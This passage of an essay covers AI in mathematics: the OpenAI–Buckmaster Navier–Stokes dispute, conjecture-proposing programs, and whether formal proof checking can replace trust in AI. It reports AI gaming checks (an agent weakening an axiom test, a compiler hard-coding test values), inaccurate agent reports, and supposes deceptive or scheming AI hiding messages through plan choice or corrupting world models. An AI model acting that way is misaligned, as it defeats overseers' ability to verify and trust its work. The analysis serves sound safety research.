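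The two sides disagree about what happened between them. Buckmaster's column below follows the reports in Quanta and in Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, and the other column follows OpenAI's announcement.

| | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI chose the problem | It turned to Navier–Stokes only after hearing about his work | The rumours and a stronger model led it to try all the open Millennium problems, and its own Euler result then made Navier–Stokes look most promising |
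| Whether it used the pair's work | He raised the possibility, because he and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models for their research | No researcher or agent saw the work before publication. It is unlikely, but the company can't rule out, that de-identified data from their usage helped improve its models |
| What it offered them | Publication arrangements that he refused, with two requests to remove Alpöge as an author because he works for Anthropic | A simultaneous release, and a joint announcement recognizing their priority |

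Buckmaster also says an OpenAI employee asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms. Buckmaster has said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

The published mathematics doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge used one, which suggests separate work. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's proof uses a smooth outside force, the route Buckmaster and Alpöge were following. But the official problem description includes that route, and OpenAI says it assigned groups of agents to all four versions.

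Who solved each problem first was easy to agree on. OpenAI recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and it claims Navier–Stokes for itself. On credit for the ideas, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society notes in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's strategy is closely related to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's and that OpenAI's paper cites them. Córdoba told Scientific American that the two were "a little bit in shock". Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the proof themselves, but that he was happy for Buckmaster.

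The race also made the mathematics harder to read. Buckmaster felt he had to publish early, and he apologized for releasing one of his three papers as what he called "AI slop". Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that both teams used Lean as a time-stamp, which let them claim a theorem before they could write a clear explanation of it. Buckmaster held back a fourth result because its Lean verification wasn't finished. So machine checking can make a race worse, because it lets a team establish that a theorem is true without taking the time to explain it, and a team that stops to explain may lose.

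Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that OpenAI's conduct, if it became normal, would force mathematicians to hide unfinished work from one another. Tao shares this concern, writing in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog that even a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its full potential. He also describes good open problems as a resource that AI companies are mining in a non-renewable way.

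Fefferman was "thrilled" that somebody had solved the problem. The European Mathematical Society also celebrated, but objected that outsiders can't use OpenAI's internal model. Mathematicians raced each other long before AI, but a human rival who heard a rumour about Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method would have needed a long time to master it, so its inventors would have had a head start. OpenAI went from hearing the rumour to having a proof in less than five days.

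The loss probably hurts people early in their careers the most. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt.

### Programs that propose conjectures

The Clay Institute, not OpenAI's agents, decided in 2000 that Navier–Stokes was important, and a rumour and the company's staff led the agents to work on it. Tsimerman expects machines to take over such decisions too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his July 2026 prediction that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. The essay replies that such gloomy forecasts treat proving theorems as the main purpose of mathematics, when its main purpose is to discover significant truths. But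 that only answers a forecast about proofs. If machines also become better at finding good conjectures and definitions, they will be discovering significant truths as well.

Attempts to automate this judgment go back to the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM. It started with simple ideas about sets and used hand-written rules to score how interesting each new concept was. It reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, but after that it found little of interest. Critics doubted how much of its success came from the scoring rules. Lenat later concluded that the programming language he used had helped, because small changes to a short piece of code in that language often happened to produce a meaningful mathematical concept.

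Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities about networks. Under its best-known rule, the program kept a new inequality only if it held for every network in the program's collection and, for at least one of them, gave a sharper bound than all the inequalities already kept. Graffiti conjectured that in a connected network, the average distance between two points is never greater than the largest number of points with no direct link between any two of them. In a chain of four points, for example, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the average is about 1.67, while the largest set of unlinked points has two members. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

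Larson later helped to rebuild this method, which shows that a simple rule can produce conjectures that good mathematicians want to prove. However, the rule only removes false or redundant inequalities, so Fajtlowicz and his readers still had to pick out the ones worth their time.

People also did much of the choosing in a 2021 DeepMind project. A neural network learned to predict an algebraic property of knots from geometric measurements, and the researchers worked out which measurements it relied on most. The mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász used this to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, and then proved a corrected version. They had chosen the question, and they recognized that the pattern the software pointed to was surprising.

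More recent work tries to learn the scoring rule. In the FERMAT project of 2025, a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that scores how interesting a mathematical concept is. Using the resulting scores, the system found more of the standard concepts of elementary number theory and finite fields than it did using hand-written rules. This is progress on AM, but the test measures how well a program finds what people already value, and the language model's training data included those concepts.

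*From Solvers to Research* describes a harder test that Peter Sarnak has proposed, the "AlphaZero Test". It asks an AI system to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture is about the coefficients that appear when one multiplies out

q · (1 − q)²⁴ · (1 − q²)²⁴ · (1 − q³)²⁴ · …

For every prime p, the coefficient of q^p should lie between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne, one of the 25 medallists, proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a large theory that others had spent decades building. To pass the test, an AI system would probably have to invent a comparable theory and recognize which of its own definitions were worth developing.

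### Registries

Other projects leave the judgment to people and try to organize the results. Tao counts Mathlib, the Erdős problems website and Palomar, the registry of formal proofs, among the useful new infrastructure. A verified theorem is of little use to someone who can't find it or can't tell what it states. Palomar addresses this problem and gives later authors a fixed version to cite.

A registry can't replace the later stages of Tao's pipeline, though. A theorem may be in Palomar because it transformed a subject or because an agent had spare computing time. Once people use the entries, the record of who used which theorems could become useful evidence of importance, as long as nobody rewards AI systems for increasing the number of uses, since an agent could easily produce a thousand trivial theorems that all cite the same one.

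### How to test a machine's sense of importance

If a company claims that its system can pick out the important theorems, the claim needs a test whose answers the system hasn't already read. First Proof, a project that Tao describes, provides such a test for problem solving. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but whose solutions they haven't posted online, and experts referee the AI systems' answers. In the second batch, at least one system gave a passing answer to seven of the ten problems.

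A test of judgment could follow the same principle. The system would rank a set of new theorems before anyone had reacted to them, and someone independent would keep the ranking secret. Years later, mathematicians would compare the ranking with what had happened to the theorems, including whether people had used their methods on other problems, taught their proofs, or added their definitions to Mathlib. The ranking should also predict these outcomes more accurately than simple predictors, such as the authors' reputations and the opinions of a few experts who saw the same theorems at the start.

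The secrecy matters because a published ranking can be self-fulfilling. If universities encouraged students to work on the theorems a machine ranked highly, those theorems would gather citations whatever their merits. For problems that are still open, an experiment could avoid this by mixing the machine's suggestions with those of experts and assigning them to research groups at random, without revealing the source of each. After a few years, the organizers could compare how many of the machine's suggestions and how many of the experts' led to new methods or to further questions that other people took up.

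The test should include theorems that an AI system has produced specifically to get high scores, as well as theorems that people wrote. Once developers train AI systems to score well, the training will push the systems toward theorems that the ranking overvalues, just as it pushes provers toward loopholes in a checker. If experts find most of the AI system's theorems dull, the ranking may still help a reader choose what to look at first, but it would be a bad target for training.

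All of this takes much longer than checking a proof. Tao calls incorporating results into the standard theory the slowest stage, and a test that waits for it could take decades. A shorter test could give specialists a month with a machine's suggestions, then count how many they chose to keep working on.

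## When checking a proof can replace trust in the AI that wrote it

A kernel can often check a proof in minutes, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the AI system that wrote it. Some researchers want to apply the same idea more widely, to get reliable software and even safe decisions from AI systems whose motives nobody can verify.

### The argument and its conditions

Suppose someone fixes a formal statement, a set of axioms and a checker without the AI system's involvement, and the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the axioms. If the checker then accepts the AI system's proof, the statement follows from the axioms.

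A sound checker accepts no invalid proofs, so a proof that passes is valid regardless of how the AI found it or what the AI's motives were. This holds even if the AI was trying to deceive the recipient. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) based a proposal for AI safety on this property in *Provably safe systems*. They wrote that people could validate proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the systems that produced them, where alignment means how well a system's goals match what people want.

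Passing tests can't replace trust in an AI the way checking a proof can. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) points out that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed set of tests. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents, which he says contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. Passing a test suite is therefore weaker evidence if the programmer may have written the code specifically to pass it.

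The argument for proofs has three conditions:

- The specification must cover everything the recipient wants to rely on. For a theorem, the specification is the formal statement with its definitions.
- The checker must be much simpler than the prover, so that people can judge it without the prover's help.
- The prover must have no influence on the specification or the checker.

All of these can fail if one AI system does the whole job. A system that writes the definitions or translates the problem can misstate it, deliberately or by mistake, as in the false definition of a perfect number.

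If the AI system also writes the test files, the recipient relies on more than the kernel. Every script that selects the theorem, lists the permitted axioms or reports success is part of the checker. In the MIP* = RE project, an agent weakened an axiom test and didn't need to change the kernel to do it. Replacing the scripts with an AI judge doesn't solve this, because the reason to trust a checker is that it is simpler than the prover, and a language model is about as complicated as the prover.

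Even when everything else is in order, the summary can claim more than the theorem, and most people read only the summary. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a partial remedy. Hickey directed a group of Claude agents that had to restate each result in simpler formal terms and prove in Lean that the original theorem implies the restatement. The restatement may therefore be weaker than the original theorem, but it can't be stronger. Readers still have to understand the definitions in the restatement.

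Hickey also barred agents from weakening a statement to get a proof accepted or controlling the tools that audited their work. Comparator enforces a similar separation, and Lean's manual lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for it.

### Why acceptance is poor evidence about the AI

Suppose that a trustworthy AI system and a deceptive one can each prove 90% of the theorems in some collection. The deceptive one submits valid proofs whenever it can, because nothing else gets past the checker. For someone who sees an accepted proof and wonders which system wrote it, the odds change by a factor of

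0.9 / 0.9 = 1,

which means they don't change at all. The recipient doesn't need to trust the author because the checker treats honest and dishonest authors alike, and for the same reason an accepted proof can't reveal which kind of author wrote it. It is evidence of mathematical ability only.

An accepted proof is therefore no evidence that the accompanying prose explanation is correct, that the result is new, that the citations are right or that the work took as many hours as claimed. The explanation may even describe a different argument, as Hansen's team says of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

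Hickey's records suggest how often such claims go wrong. In 37 days his agents produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean mathematics, and no invalid proof entered the record. But in the two weeks from July 7, a numbered list of design errors caught by the kernel and by agents checking one another reached 256. These included out-of-date citations and measurements that the agents had reported too broadly. On the last morning, a literature search found public predecessors for two results that the agents had believed were the first of their kind.

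Even Hickey's recorded working time was wrong at first, because the records counted messages typed by an agent as his. Correcting this reduced his time in one period of almost five days from 44 hours 25 minutes to 37 hours 21 minutes. The list includes only the errors that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many others remain.

An AI's good behavior on proofs is also a poor guide to its behavior on other tasks. If only valid proofs earn a reward, the AI has a reason to produce them, but it has no similar reason to report truthfully on a task where a false report would earn the same reward.

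### A compression program with a correctness proof

Software is a harder case than mathematics. Any valid proof of a theorem is enough to establish it, but two programs that meet the same specification can differ in everything the specification leaves out, and the recipient has to run the one the AI system chose. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that passes every test but whose running time depends on the secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by timing the library. A proof that the library returns the right answers wouldn't rule this out either. To rule it out, the specification has to require that the running time doesn't depend on the key.

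De Moura's main case is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude produce it with minimal guidance. Claude wrote the program, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. With shortened names, the main theorem is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
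    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, if you compress less than 1 GB of data at any compression level and then decompress it, you get the original data back. This is a valuable guarantee, but it is much narrower than "the program is correct". The following program satisfies it too, even without the size limit:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
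def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

This program does nothing, so the data always comes back unchanged. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or readable by other programs. The do-nothing program would fail zlib's tests, so the tests still matter. The theorem also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles files the compressor didn't produce, such as damaged or malicious ones.

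Claude chose the size limit itself. According to de Moura, the limit relates to a cap on computation steps that Claude used in the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. The limit does little harm because anyone can see it in the theorem's statement. But a month later, de Moura's slides for a March 30 talk, *Lean* (2026), omitted it and described the code as proved correct "For every possible input". By May 8, de Moura's slides for another talk, also titled *Lean* (2026), showed the theorem with its limit and called the result "round-trip correctness".

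kirancodes.me describes an April experiment in which Claude attacked the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code that was supposed to have no bugs. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours, tried 105,823,818 inputs, and led to the discovery of two bugs.

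One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives. This part reads the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of billions of gigabytes therefore crashes the program. Nobody had stated any theorems about this part, yet the blog post introduces the code under test as "purely the verified code", which shows how easily unproved code gets called verified when it accompanies proved code.

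The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but its 64-bit arithmetic starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For the largest possible n, the sum was

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into that space, which could overwrite other memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records a fix on April 14. Lean now reports an out-of-memory error instead.

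Neither bug contradicts the theorem, because the archive code was outside the specification and the runtime was part of the trusted base. A mathematician who suspects the runtime can recheck the proof with a kernel that doesn't use it. But someone compressing files has to run the program, so they depend on the runtime every time.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which kirancodes.me presents as the remarkable part of the result. This impressive finding may owe more to the Lean language than to the proof. Lean's type system rules out many such errors in any program, and the archive code, which had no theorems, also had no memory errors of its own. A better test of what the proof added would compare lean-zip with an unverified Lean program and look for wrong output as well as crashes.

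Many products described as verified are mixtures like this one. Hickey's agents also designed a computer chip. In the version they submitted on August 10, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs that the Lean kernel had checked, and the agents had written the rest in an ordinary hardware language. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) has an AI system score how well a product matches each part of a patent claim, then uses Lean to certify a calculation based on the scores. If the AI system gives a high score to a feature the product lacks, the certificate is still valid, but the conclusion may be wrong.

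### Proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending the argument to what AI systems do in the world. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee would hold even if nobody understood how the AI system worked inside.

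The world model does the job that axioms do in mathematics, since the proof takes it as given. Dalrymple and colleagues show what this means with a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, the plan should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of no error is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The proof adds no further doubt, but it doesn't establish the value of ε. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

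Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of what happens when people follow its advice. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

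*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. In one of its examples, engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

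Dickson's hardest case is a DNA synthesis machine that must prove each sequence harmless. He thinks this would require simulating whole human bodies for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being precise. For example, a model that only guarantees a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and refusing to make the sequence if one could. This would block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

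Her reply answers the claim that a useful guarantee needs a perfect simulation, but it doesn't fully answer the DNA example. Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools. A check on how viruses enter cells would miss those, so the specification would again be incomplete.

An AI system could also hide something harmful in its choice among acceptable plans. If 1,023 plans meet the specification and the system can also decline to answer, it has 1,024 options, enough to encode a 10-bit message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The choice of plan then matters as little as the choice between two valid proofs of a theorem.

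She would also have a monitor compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. This reduces dependence on the model, as long as the divergence shows up before the damage is done.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour above a certain complexity. This limit makes a design that blocks whatever lacks a proof less useful, because some safe actions will always be blocked, but it doesn't let unsafe ones through.

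Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people will do. She considers it promising for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood. She also says people shouldn't let AI write the world models on its own, since a mistaken or scheming system could corrupt the assumptions behind every later proof.

The proponents' work has since moved towards software, where Dickson's objection is weakest. Dalrymple led a programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that his leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working with the messaging service Signal and the Lean FRO to verify Signal's protocol and code in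 Lean, according to the Lean FRO (2026).

In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised plan, Ammann (2026) notes that formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers in an earlier American project, even on a crewed helicopter. The evidence is weaker for AI agents that act on ordinary instructions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually had the right form but often the wrong meaning. The only approach with demonstrated commercial use was monitoring agents as they run, which gives guarantees for one or a few steps at a time.

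Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easy to produce. The plan therefore funds tools, some of them AI-assisted, that help people write and audit specifications. Ammann assumes that nobody will have to trust the AI blindly, but acknowledges that how much the AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.
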